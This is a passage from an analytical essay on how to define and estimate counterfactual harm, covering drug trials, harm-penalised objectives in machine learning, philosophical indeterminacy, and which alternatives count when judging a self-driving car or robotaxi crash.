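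Richens and colleagues say the theorem has "profound consequences" for training safe agents, because all standard machine learning algorithms use factual objectives. The theorem does show that no fixed set of values assigned to outcomes can replace a concern about harm in every environment. But it shows only that a bad change in the environment exists, not how likely one is. It also assumes that the objective stays fixed, so it would not apply to clinicians who understood why patients were dying and revised the values after such a change.

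Some objectives use counterfactuals but can still be estimated from data. Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, consider a judge who can release a defendant, release him under supervision or detain him until trial. One might penalise the judge for detaining someone who would have committed no crime if released. This penalty depends on the decision and on one unobserved outcome. Koch and Imai prove that, with data from something like a randomised trial, one can estimate how decisions compare on a counterfactual loss if and only if the loss is a sum of terms like this, each involving a single potential outcome. Every such loss ranks decisions in the same way as some ordinary loss when there are only two options, but may not when there are three or more.

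The harm in the two-treatment case doesn't have this form, because it depends on a *pair* of outcomes: the patient dies with the treatment and would have lived without it. The sums that Koch and Imai describe can't detect this harm, because their expected values depend only on how common each outcome is under each action. Those values, too, are the same in both rows of the table for drugs A and B.

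### The dose of an antipsychotic

Richens and colleagues also tried their objective on real data about aripiprazole, an antipsychotic. The data came from *Dose-response meta-analysis of differences in means* (Crippa and Orsini, 2016), which combined five randomised trials to estimate how much each dose improves symptoms. The average improvement over placebo peaks at 10.4 points on a standard symptom scale, at 19.3 mg a day, and falls slightly at higher doses.

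Richens and colleagues took the improvement as the utility and a dose of zero as the default. Their model for a dose *a* is

*y* = θ₁*a* + θ₂*f*(*a*) + ε,

where *f* is a smooth curve, θ₁ and θ₂ vary randomly around their estimated values, and ε is noise. A harm occurs when θ₁ and θ₂ take values that make the dose worse than no drug. Higher doses magnify the variation in θ₁ and θ₂, so the expected harm rises with the dose.

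With λ = 0, the best dose is 19.3 mg, which has the greatest average effect. Raising λ to 100 lowers the best dose to 17.3 mg. Near 19.3 mg, the average effect hardly changes with the dose, but the expected harm changes steeply. Richens and colleagues report that a lower dose can therefore reduce harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the effect. That reduction requires a dose of about 16.3 mg. At 17.3 mg, their formula gives about 78% less harm for a loss of roughly 1% of the effect.

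These percentages refer to a very small expected harm. At 19.3 mg, the formula gives an expected harm of about 0.005 points, compared with an average gain of 10.4, so moving the dose by 2 mg requires a weight as large as 100.

The model also treats uncertainty about the average curve as variation between patients. The variances of θ₁ and θ₂ in Crippa and Orsini measure this uncertainty, which would shrink with more trials. Individual patients varied far more, with standard deviations of 18 to 29 points within the trial groups. That variation belongs in ε, but the model assumes that a patient's ε would be the same at any dose, so it cancels out of the harm. Richens and colleagues also leave out the reported negative covariance between θ₁ and θ₂. If it is included, the expected harm at 19.3 mg falls below a billionth of a point, and a weight of 100 no longer noticeably affects the dose.

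So the study shows how to apply the objective to a curve of this kind, but it isn't evidence that 19.3 mg harms patients or that 17.3 mg is safer. Crippa and Orsini offer a more ordinary reason to consider a lower dose. About 10.4 mg gives 80% of the maximum effect and may avoid some side effects, which the symptom score doesn't measure.

### Sixteen per cent and twenty per cent

Beckers and colleagues agree that doctors prefer treatment 1 because it does less harm, but their definition gives different amounts of harm, 16% for treatment 1 and 20% for treatment 2. They set the default utility to that of a cured patient, compare each treatment with all the alternatives instead of only with no treatment, and use actual causation instead of the but-for test. Like Richens and colleagues, they assume that a patient's responses to the different options are independent.

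Treatment 1 fails to save 20% of patients. Treatment 2 would have saved 80% of them, so treatment 1 is a but-for cause of death for 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of all patients. The other 4% would have died under every option. Beckers and colleagues find no fact that, if held fixed, would have let these patients live under a different option, so treatment 1 did not cause their deaths.

Treatment 2 also leaves 20% of patients dead. Four-fifths of them, again 16% of all patients, would have lived with treatment 1. The other 4% would have died whatever the doctor did, but treatment 2 killed them before the disease could, as the heart attack killed Batman before the cannonball could. You can hold fixed the fact that the disease did not kill them, and then they would have lived without treatment 2. So treatment 2 caused all the deaths, and the harm is 20%.

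The whole difference between the treatments therefore comes from patients whom nobody could have saved. That seems the wrong explanation of the doctors' preference. Surely they worry about treatment 2 because of the robust patients, who would have been fine without treatment.

The difference also depends on details of the causal model, which Beckers and colleagues say they do not need to give. Suppose treatment 2 clears the disease in everyone, but the allergic reaction then kills 20% of them. Consider a patient who dies after treatment 1 and would have died under every option. Because she had no allergic reaction, AC2 permits holding that fact fixed while switching her to treatment 2, which would then have cured her. Treatment 1 now counts as causing her death, so its harm rises to 20% and the two treatments tie. As with the drowning soldier, the verdict relies on a rescue that could not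 have worked.

The rival figures are still open to Beckers and colleagues' objection that, with a no-treatment baseline, a hospital that turns every patient away harms nobody. On Beckers and colleagues' own definition, the hospital harms 46% of patients, because half die without treatment and at least one of the two treatments would have saved 92% of those. If Richens and colleagues use standard care as the baseline instead, and standard care is treatment 1, the hospital harms the 30% of patients whom treatment 1 would have saved.

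| | Harm compared with no treatment | Harm compared with treatment 1 | Harm according to Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 30% | 46% |
| Treatment 1 | 0 | 0 | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 10% | 16% | 20% |

Richens and colleagues object in turn that treatment 1 never leaves a patient worse off than no treatment would have, yet by the definition in the last column, it harms 16% of them. If a patient would have done better on another drug, people usually say the drug she took was less effective for her, not that it harmed her. Medical researchers likewise report a drug's harms by comparison with a control group. Richens and colleagues allow that comparing with the best option might suit a doctor who could foresee how each patient would respond. But without that foresight, a doctor harms at least 16% of patients by this definition, whichever option she chooses.

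Comparing with the best option also makes a drug's harm depend on what else is available. Suppose a company introduces a third treatment that saves 80% of patients, independently of how they respond to the others. The harm of treatment 1 then rises from 16% to 19.2%, although everyone who takes it fares as before. That rise makes sense if the complaint is that a doctor overlooked something better, but much less sense as a description of what treatment 1 does to people.

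### When the baseline moves

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares actions in pairs, rather than against a fixed default or the best option. It defines an individual as harmed if she does worse under the action that is better on average than she would have done under the other one. The *harm rate* is the proportion of people harmed in this way.

Comparing in pairs can lead in a circle, as Sawant and Stensrud (2025) argue in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*. They imagine three options for patients with latent tuberculosis and rank the possible outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects):

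| | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | Death (1), for one patient in six | Latent tuberculosis (4), for five in six |
| Strong antibiotics | Extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2), for half | Cure with side effects (5), for half |
| Weak antibiotics | Multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3), for five in six | Cure without side effects (6), for one in six |

Suppose doctors adopt a new treatment whenever it benefits at least as many patients as it harms, compared with the current standard of care. Between a half and two-thirds of patients do better on strong antibiotics than with no treatment, so the doctors adopt them. Between a half and two-thirds do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, so the doctors switch again. But at least two-thirds of patients do worse on weak antibiotics than they would have with no treatment. Sawant and Stensrud conclude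 that it is better to compare treatments by expected utility, which can't produce such a cycle. If the ranks are used as utilities, all three options average 3.5.

They include Richens and colleagues among those who use the counterfactual definition, but the circle depends on counting patients without considering how much each one gains or loses. The harm-penalised objective weighs these amounts, and favours leaving the current standard only if expected utility rises by more than λ times the expected harm. Each switch therefore raises expected utility, so no series of switches can return to its starting point, even if the baseline moves every time.

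## A drug trial that cannot show who was harmed: estimating harm from data

The tuberculosis example gave ranges, such as "between a half and two-thirds" of patients, because nobody can observe the same patient both on and off a drug. A trial measures how many people die in each group. To count the people a drug harmed, you would also need to know how many of those who died on it would have lived without it.

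Trial data do put limits on the answer. There are four types of patient, depending on what would happen to them with and without the drug:

| | Would live untreated | Would die untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Would live on the drug | Unaffected | Saved |
| Would die on the drug | Harmed | Unaffected |

Suppose that 50% of patients die untreated and 20% die on the drug. The harmed patients all die on the drug, so they make up at most 20% of patients. They would also all live untreated, so they make up at most 50%, but the first limit is tighter. There may also be no harmed patients, because everyone who dies on the drug could be among the 50% who would have died anyway. The share harmed is therefore between 0 and 20%. In general, if *s*₁ is the survival rate with treatment and *s*₀ the rate without it,

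max(0, *s*₀ − *s*₁) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(1 − *s*₁, *s*₀).

The share saved always equals the share harmed plus *s*₁ − *s*₀. Here that difference is 30 percentage points, so the share saved is between 30% and 50%.

Richens and colleagues compared two imaginary treatments that both have these death rates. A trial therefore gives the same range for the share of patients harmed by each, although on the researchers' assumptions treatment 1 harms nobody and treatment 2 harms 10% of patients. A trial alone can prove that a drug harmed someone only if the drug lowers the overall survival rate. It can rule out harm only if everyone who takes the drug survives or everyone who goes without it dies.

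### Narrowing the range

One way to narrow the range is to divide patients into groups that respond differently. Suppose a blood test could identify the robust patients, who recover untreated. In a trial of treatment 2, 20% of the robust patients would die, and the treatment must have harmed all of those who died, who are 10% of all patients. It can't have harmed the patients who aren't robust, since they would have died anyway. In a trial of treatment 1, every robust patient would live, so the harm is zero. Real tests predict recovery less well than this, and Sawant and Stensrud note that information about patients does not guarantee an exact figure.

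Another way is to assume *monotonicity*, which means that the treatment never makes anyone worse off. The share harmed is then zero and the share saved is exactly 30%, but this assumes the answer to the doctor's question.

A third way is to combine the trial with records of people who chose their own treatment. Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, imagine a drug for a deadly disease. In the trial, 49% of treated patients and 21% of untreated patients survive, with the same rates for men and women. From the trial alone, the share harmed could be anything from 0 to 21% for either sex. After the drug is approved, a survey finds that 70% of men and 70% of women take it. Among women, 27% of those who take it survive, compared with 70% of those who don't. Among men, 70% survive whether or not they take it.

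Mueller and Pearl assume that the drug affects people in the same way whether they choose it or a trial assigns it to them. You can then work out how each group would have fared with the other option. The male takers who survive are 49% of all men (70% of 70%). According to the trial, 49% is also the share of men who would survive if all of them took the drug, so none of the non-takers would have survived on it. Similarly, the male non-takers who survive are 21% of all men, which is the share who would survive if nobody took it. So none of the takers would have survived without it. The same method gives the figures for women:

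| Survival rate | Takers, with the drug | Takers, without it | Non-takers, with the drug | Non-takers, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 27% | 0 | 100% | 70% |
| Men | 70% | 0 | 0 | 70% |

The drug would harm no women, because those who took it would all have died without it, and those who didn't take it would all have survived with it. But it would have killed the men who survived without taking it, who make up 21% of all men. Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman should take the drug without hesitation, while a man has to consider a 21% chance that it will kill him.

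The figure of 21% in that warning is right only for a man whose inclination to take the drug is unknown. The table implies that every man whom the drug would save took it and every man whom it would kill avoided it. A man inclined to take it therefore has no chance of being harmed by it, and a man inclined to avoid it has a 70% chance.

Mueller and Pearl chose numbers that give exact answers, but say real data often give only a range. They also acknowledge that people in trials differ from other patients and may respond differently because they know they are in a trial. If so, the two sets of figures can't be combined this simply.

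### The dispute about personalised medicine

Mueller and Pearl think doctors should consider how many patients a drug saves and how many it harms, not just the difference between the two. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023), Dawid and Senn defend the standard rule of treating patients if treatment improves the average outcome. They object that nobody can know how a treatment changes an individual's outcome, before or after the decision, so even extensive data on other patients can't fully determine the share harmed. They call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided". In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid described Pearl's analysis as "utterly meaningless".

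Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine*, contrast counterfactual harm with *interventionist harm*. A treatment does interventionist harm if the average outcome is worse with it than with the alternative. A good trial can measure this without assuming anything about what would have happened to individuals. Neither of the treatments with an 80% survival rate does interventionist harm compared with no treatment.

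Sarvet and Stensrud warn that when the outcome is death, more people will generally die under a policy chosen to limit counterfactual harm. A doctor who applies the harm-penalised utility with a weight λ of 2 wants a drug to save more than three people for each one it kills. For Mueller and Pearl's men, the drug saves 49% and kills 21%, so she would withhold it from all of them. Survival would then fall from 49% to 21%, which is 28 more deaths for every 100 men. She could say that she is responsible for deaths she causes in a way that she isn't for deaths from the disease, but that reason concerns her own role rather than the men's interests.

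Mueller and Pearl objected to the idea that a rational person could use the interventionist perspective alone. In their *Rejoinder* (2024), Sarvet and Stensrud prove that counterfactual and interventionist analyses always agree about whether there is harm. For example, a counterfactual analysis shows that the imaginary drug would kill 21% of men, and an interventionist who looks at takers and non-takers separately finds that it would lower survival among male non-takers from 70% to zero. In *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Watson and Beckers (2026) explain that, in general, the combined data prove harm to someone if and only if the treatment's average effect is negative among takers or among non-takers.

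An interventionist can therefore recognise the danger to men. She would advise the non-takers to keep avoiding the drug and let the takers have it, which saves more lives than giving it to all men or to none.

However, this agreement covers only harm that the data can prove. Treatment 2 kills people without lowering the survival rate, and a harm-averse doctor may want to avoid it even though she can't prove it has harmed anyone.

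Watson and Beckers point out that such a doctor does not need to know the exact share of patients harmed. With a weight of λ, she should treat if that share is less than the rise in survival divided by λ, so she only needs to know that its upper limit is below this value. For treatments 1 and 2, survival rises by 30 percentage points and the upper limit is 20%, so she can use either if her λ is below 1.5, without knowing which one kills people. Dawid and Senn used an example with λ = 2 to show that the share harmed can remain unknown even with survey data. Watson and Beckers calculate that the data in that example justify treatment for any λ below 2.33.

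They also propose a weaker form of monotonicity for cases where recovery is partly a matter of chance, even given all its causes. Ordinary monotonicity would then require every patient to be either certain to recover with the treatment or certain not to recover without it. The weaker form says only that the treatment never lowers anyone's *chance* of recovery. Watson and Beckers apply it to Mueller and Pearl's trial results, combined with a different imaginary survey:

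| Data and assumptions | Share harmed | Treatment justified for λ below |
|---|---|---|
| Trial only | 0 to 21% | 1.33 |
| Trial and survey | 0 to 16% | 1.75 |
| Trial and survey, and the drug never lowers anyone's chance | 0 to 11.5% | 2.44 |
| Trial and survey, and the drug never harms anyone | 0 | No limit |

For a doctor with λ = 2, the weaker assumption is enough to settle the decision. This assumption implies that survival in the survey lies between the two rates in the trial, so data can refute it, but passing this test doesn't prove that it is true.

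### Tuberculosis with a fixed baseline

The ranges behind Sawant and Stensrud's circular ranking of tuberculosis treatments come from the same reasoning as the range of 0 to 20%. Half of patients given strong antibiotics end up with extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis. This is worse than latent tuberculosis, which five-sixths of patients would have if untreated, but better than death, which the other sixth would suffer. So the antibiotics harm everyone in the drug-resistant half except those who would otherwise have died, and the share of all patients harmed is between a third and a half.

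The ranking goes in a circle because each comparison uses a different baseline. If you always compare with no treatment, strong antibiotics harm between a third and a half of patients, weak antibiotics harm between two-thirds and five-sixths, and giving no treatment harms nobody. Each option then has a single amount of harm, even if the data don't determine it exactly, and ranking options by a single number can't produce a circle.

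Weighting losses by size changes which antibiotics do less harm. A patient harmed by strong antibiotics drops two places on the scale of six outcomes, from 4 to 2, while a patient harmed by weak ones drops only one, from 4 to 3. The expected harm is between 0.67 and 1 for strong antibiotics and between 0.67 and 0.83 for weak ones. If a patient's outcomes under the different options are independent, it is 0.83 for strong and 0.69 for weak, so the weak ones now do less harm.

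But a fixed baseline has a cost of its own, as the expected harm under each possible baseline shows (again assuming independence):

| | Compared with no treatment | Compared with strong antibiotics | Compared with weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Strong antibiotics | 0.83 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Weak antibiotics | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0 |

Because the three options have the same average utility, anyone averse to harm will choose the one that does the least harm. That option is always the baseline, so the choice of baseline determines which treatment they choose.

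Sawant and Stensrud prefer to rank treatments by expected utility, which requires a scale for valuing outcomes but no baseline. The ranking can depend heavily on the scale. If the six outcomes are worth 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics are best and no treatment is worst. If they are worth 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order of the treatments is reversed, even though both scales rank the outcomes in the same order. The harm-penalised objective requires a baseline as well as a scale, which adds another choice that people can dispute.

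### Two methods from machine learning

Researchers who want software to limit counterfactual harm have to make up for the missing observations with assumptions. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies software that helps people classify images by giving them a short list of possible labels, from which they have to choose one. This can make people more accurate on average, but it does harm when someone who would have been right alone gets the answer wrong with the list.

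Some software helps people label images by shortening the list of labels they choose from. If anyone who would pick the right label from a long list would also pick it from a shorter list that still contains it, the software does harm only when it leaves out the right label and the user would have found it alone. Designers can count these cases using records of people working without help, so they can estimate the harm before anyone uses the software. They can then make the lists long enough to keep the average harm below a chosen limit. This guarantee also assumes that new images and users resemble those in the records.

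No experiment can check the assumption about lists, because it concerns what the same person would do with two different lists. An experiment can test a weaker assumption, that shorter lists containing the right label don't lower people's *average* success rate, but this assumption gives only a range for the harm. When the list contains the right label, people may make as many mistakes with it as they would alone, and each mistake could be made by someone who would have been right without the list. The upper limit therefore includes the full rate of mistakes that people make alone on such images. On one set of noisy photographs, simulated users working alone were right 77% of the time, so the range could be up to 23 percentage points wide. Straitouri and colleagues report that the range is often wide in practice.

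Their main experiments rely on the stronger assumption. Every setting that shortened the lists did some harm, and the most accurate settings exceeded a harm limit of 1%. A second data set, with 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who used the lists, showed the same conflict between accuracy and harm.

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* deals with treatments that doctors adjust over time. It assumes that the records include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. This allows one to estimate the average outcome *r* and standard deviation σ of a treatment for patients in a given state, and the corresponding *r*′ and σ′ for a reference treatment. The method then uses a *copula*, a function that combines two separate distributions into a joint one. If the outcomes follow bell curves, the share of patients who do worse than they would have on the reference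 treatment is

Φ((*r*′ − *r*) / √(σ² + σ′² − 2ρσσ′)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρ is the correlation between a patient's two outcomes.

But the data contain no information about ρ. Suppose a treatment raises the average outcome by one point and both standard deviations are one point. The treatment harms nobody if ρ = 1, 24% of patients if ρ = 0, and 31% if ρ = −1. The paper recommends trying a range of values for ρ.

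The paper tests the method on a data set of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, each followed for 60 months. A policy that ignores harm achieves an average outcome of 6.06 and has an estimated harm rate of 26.8%. With a moderate penalty for harm, the outcome falls by about 15%, to between 5.1 and 5.2, and the harm rate falls to between 8% and 11%, depending on ρ. But the paper reports the same 26.8% for the first policy whether ρ is 0, 0.5 or 1, although the formula makes the harm rate depend on ρ. The evaluation therefore seems to have used a single value of ρ. If so, the results don't show how uncertain the harm rates are.

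### Whether there is a fact to estimate

An estimate of ρ can be wrong only if there is a right answer. Pitcovski and Peet (2022) argue in *Counterfactuals, indeterminacy, and value* that if the laws of physics involve chance, the counterfactual comparative account almost never gives a definite answer about harm.

On the standard theory, a person would have been better off without an event only if she is better off in *all* the nearest worlds where it doesn't happen. These worlds share our history until shortly before the event and obey the same laws. On some interpretations of quantum mechanics, the laws fix only the probability of each development, so strange things happen in a few of these worlds. Suppose a woman dies at 20. In most of the nearest worlds where she survives, the rest of her life is worth 2, 4 or 6 units. In another, a freak quantum event damages her brain's pain centre,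 and the rest of her life is worth −10. Her death could count as anything from a harm of 6 to a benefit of 10. Nearly every event has strange alternatives like this, so hardly any event is definitely harmful.

One could reply that a single world is the nearest, although nothing explains why that world is nearest. It would probably be an ordinary world, but we could never be sure. The reply therefore implies that, for all we know, famines and genocides benefited their victims, which Pitcovski and Peet think is unacceptable.

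It seems more natural to ignore the freak worlds, either by considering what happens in most of the nearest worlds or by counting freak worlds as further away. Pitcovski and Peet object that strange things sometimes happen in the actual world. In December 2020, the winning numbers in South Africa's national lottery were 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. Imagine Buster, whose life is far worse than death. He jumps off a cliff, a passer-by saves him, and he then wins a share of that lottery, which makes his life just worth living, so being saved benefited him slightly. But suppose he had died. In nearly all the worlds that are nearest to that one and in which someone saves him, he doesn't win, and his life stays terrible. His death would therefore have benefited him too, and by much more than the rescue did. The same problem arises if claims about harm can be highly but not completely true.

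A structural causal model avoids this result because it holds the noise fixed. The lottery draw is part of the noise, so if you first suppose that Buster died and then suppose that someone saved him after all, he wins again. This works well for a draw that would have taken place anyway, but it is less convincing for chance events that never took place. Pitcovski and Peet describe a driver called Ruth who plans to toss a coin at the next junction. On heads, she will turn right and probably find treasure, and on tails, she will turn left and probably be enslaved by a gang. She dies before she gets there. A modeller could give the coin a noise value, but would have to invent it. Pitcovski and Peet accept that there is no definite answer about whether Ruth's death harmed her, and object only when the same is true of nearly every death.

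Wingårdh thinks most standard cases of harm lack a definite answer too. Medicine may provide many examples, since whether a patient would have recovered without treatment could depend on what she would have done instead of going to the clinic, and perhaps on chance events in her body that never took place.

Defenders of the counterfactual account could deny that "she might not have been better off" contradicts "she would have been better off". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on counterfactuals describes the view behind this claim of contradiction as controversial. If the two statements are compatible, the woman who died at 20 may still have been harmed, even if there was a small chance of a terrible alternative. But the defenders would still have to explain what makes the "would" statement true, which leads back to the options Pitcovski and Peet criticise.

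They could instead replace the missing fact with a probability. If one man punches another, the victim would very probably have been better off without the punch, and a court rarely needs more than that. Watson and Beckers take a similar approach to treatments, using models in which the outcome can remain a matter of chance even after all its causes are fixed. The outcomes with and without treatment are then two independent draws. Watson and Beckers prove that, without further assumptions, the data put the same limits on the share of patients harmed as they would if every patient had a definite counterfactual outcome. The range for the two treatments is therefore 0 to 20% in either case.

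The meaning of the share does depend on it. Suppose a useless pill leaves every patient's chance of recovery at 50%. If whether a patient would recover with the pill is independent of whether she would recover without it, a quarter of patients would recover only without it, so the pill counts as harming 25% of them. Watson and Beckers recognise that their measure includes harm of this kind, and suggest that people who use it could choose a lower λ. But it is strange to say that a pill with no effect harms anyone. One could instead say that a treatment harms a patient only if it lowers her chance of a good outcome, which applies the interventionist definition to one person. The useless pill then harms nobody, but a drug that improves a patient's chances and then kills her through a rare reaction doesn't count as harming her either.

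## A self-driving car that hits the fence: which alternatives count

The options in the drug examples were known, but people can disagree about what else a machine could have done. Beckers and colleagues begin their paper with a self-driving car on a highway whose sensors detect a stationary car ahead. The system could alert Bob, the driver, but the maker assumes drivers need ten seconds to react, and the car will hit the obstacle in eight. It steers into the safety fence instead, which injures Bob. Hitting the stationary car would have injured him much more severely. But Bob says if the car had alerted him, he would have swerved around the obstacle and escaped unhurt.

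### Harm and strict harm

A slightly simplified version of their model has four variables. *C* is 1 if there is a stationary car ahead. *F* is 1 if Bob's car steers into the fence and 0 if it does nothing. *K* is 1 if it hits the stationary car, and *O* is the outcome for Bob, measured by its utility. The equations are:

- *F* = *C*. The car steers into the fence only because of the obstacle.
- *K* = *C* ∧ ¬*F*. It hits the stationary car unless it steers away.
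- *O* = 0.5 if *F* = 1, 0 if *K* = 1, and 1 if both are 0.

| | *F* | *K* | *O* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Car does nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car does nothing, holding *K* at 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the default utility is 1, the utility of being unhurt. Bob's actual utility is below that, so H1 holds. The bottom row satisfies H2, in the same way that ignoring the cannonball made the heart attack a cause of Batman's death. The car therefore harmed Bob.

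That verdict seems harsh, since the only other option in the model was worse for him. Beckers and colleagues therefore define *strict harm*, which also requires:

- H3: *u*(*O* = *o*) ≤ *u*(*O* = *o*″), where *o*″ is the outcome that the alternative would have produced if you hold nothing fixed.

In the middle row, *o*″ has a utility of 0, which is less than 0.5, so H3 fails and the harm is not strict. Doing nothing would have strictly harmed Bob. In general, if an act does harm but not strict harm compared with some alternative, that alternative would have done strict harm. The maker can therefore admit that the car harmed Bob and argue that the harm was justified.

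Ties count as strict harm. If a mother can save only one of her two children, and losing either would be just as bad for her, each choice strictly harms her.

### Adding an option

Bob's version of the model gives *F* a third value, 2, for alerting the driver. If he is right about his driving, this option leads to *O* = 1 with nothing held fixed. H3 now holds, and the car strictly harmed him. He and the maker agree about what happened and how bad it was, but they list different options.

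They may also disagree about what an alert would have achieved. Bob would have had eight seconds to take over and steer clear. If he had been too slow, an alert would have led to the worse crash, so adding it to the list of alternatives makes no difference.

The definition requires only one suitable alternative, so adding options can turn an act into a strict harm but can never do the reverse. If the options include leaving the car in the garage, almost any injury in a car becomes a strict harm, so someone has to decide which alternatives count.

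Beckers and colleagues recognise this in their version of Shiffrin's rescue case, where Veronica accidentally breaks Betty's arm while pulling her out of a river. If the only options are this rescue and no rescue, they find no harm. If the options include a gentler rescue, Veronica may have harmed Betty, depending on the default. They say reasonable people may disagree about whether a gentler rescue was possible, and that anyone using the definition in practice needs guidelines.

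But their first verdict also depends on leaving out a variable. Suppose you add one for whether Betty drowns, just as they added one for hitting the stationary car, and hold it at its actual value. Then, without the rescue, she would be unhurt. If that is the default, Veronica harmed her, though not strictly. Strict harm is therefore the more useful notion here, but it depends heavily on the list.

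### What the machine could do as built

The simplest rule is to count only the actions that the car's software allowed. This is easy to check, but it lets the maker influence the verdict by building a less capable car. If the software could do nothing except steer into the fence, there would be no alternative to compare with that action, and the car would not count as harming anyone by steering there.

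The hospital whose automated system missed a brain tumour has a similar defence. It wants to count only outcomes that were possible under its own policy, but the same system would presumably give the same answer for the same scan, so there would be no alternative outcome to compare. The family also wants to count what would have happened if a doctor had read the scan.

Suppose 1,000 patients have operable tumours. Doctors would miss 100 of them and the system misses 60, with independent errors. The system then finds 94 tumours that doctors would have missed, but misses 54 that they would have found. The hospital can correctly say that 40 more patients get a correct diagnosis, even though 54 families can correctly say that a doctor would have seen the tumour.

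Neither side has mentioned the option of having both a doctor and the system read every scan. Together they would miss only six tumours. This would take up doctors' time and probably cause more false alarms, but if the hospital has the resources to do it, it can't defend its policy as the best one available.

### What a reasonable designer would have made possible

We can also assess the maker's decision to build the car this way, in which case the alternatives are other designs. US product liability law often does this. A court opinion in CALI's *Design Defects (Socratic Script)*, a law-school text, quotes the test from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law published in 1998. A design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and omitting it makes the product not reasonably safe.

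In *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design*, Henderson and Twerski, two of the drafters, explain that plaintiffs must meet this requirement in most design cases but not all. They argue that it reflects the majority position in American case law, though Pennsylvania's Supreme Court declined to adopt it.

Bob's proposal may fail this test even if he is right about himself. Suppose a share *p* of drivers would respond to the alert in time and escape unhurt, while the rest would hit the stationary car. Alerting drivers then has an average utility of *p*, compared with 0.5 for steering into the fence, so it is better only if more than half of drivers would respond in time. They wouldn't if most people need ten seconds. Bob would have a stronger case if he argued for sensors with a longer range, or for software that can swerve around an obstacle itself.

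The older, competing *consumer expectation* test compares the product's danger with what an ordinary user would expect. It resembles a default utility because it sets a level of safety without specifying another design.

Courts use these tests to decide whether a product is defective, but they aren't needed to establish that Bob is injured. The reasonable-design test would be an odd definition of harm. An alternative that costs too much is not reasonable, so whether the car harmed Bob could depend on the price of a sensor.

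### What a human driver would have done

People more often compare driverless cars with human drivers, but they differ on which human driver to use. On January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi struck a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), from the US National Transportation Safety Board, gives the preliminary facts. The girl got out of a car in a queue and ran into the road in front of it. The taxi was travelling at 17 mph in a 25-mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mph zone. She reported minor injuries.

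According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the taxi braked to under 6 mph before it hit her, and the company's model predicts that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If that driver is the baseline, the taxi benefited her.

An attentive driver is a stricter standard than an average one. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) describes a simulated driver who is never impaired and always watches the source of danger. In simulated conflicts, this driver avoided 62.5% of the crashes by braking or swerving.

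But the standard covers only what happens after the danger appears. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman argues for comparing the robotaxi with a "careful and competent" driver, who would have slowed down on seeing children and double-parked cars at school drop-off time. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he also suggested that such a driver might have taken a different route.

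In terms of a causal model, Waymo's comparison replaces the driver at the moment the girl appears and holds the speed at 17 mph. Koopman's comparison changes how the car was driving before that. His seems better for deciding whether the taxi harmed her, because the taxi's speed was part of its behavior rather than a given circumstance.

The taxi may not have needed to go much slower to avoid hitting her. Equally hard braking over the same distance reduces the square of a car's speed by the same amount, whatever its starting speed. Since 17² − 6² = 253, which is just under 16², a taxi doing 15 mph would probably have stopped before reaching her. This rough estimate ignores how far she would have run in the meantime. A human with slower reactions would have had to drive even more slowly to stop in time.

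### The newest crash rates

Comparisons of whole fleets use a less demanding standard, the average human driver. The newest figures come from Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta by the end of June 2026. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Their rate of crashes with a serious injury or a death was 95% lower. Waymo does not report deaths separately because its cars have driven too few miles for a reliable comparison.

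The reductions vary widely by type of crash:

| Crashes with an injury | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

To build the human benchmark, researchers at Waymo and elsewhere divided the number of vehicles in police-reported crashes by the miles people drove in the same areas. They left out freeways and gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They also raised the injury figure to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction about 74%, so the result does not depend on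 it.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reached similar conclusions from a smaller sample of about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024. Companies had to report even trivial bumps, so the researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. On that basis, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. Its rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher, but that figure is based on three crashes, so the true rate could be much lower or much higher than that of human drivers.

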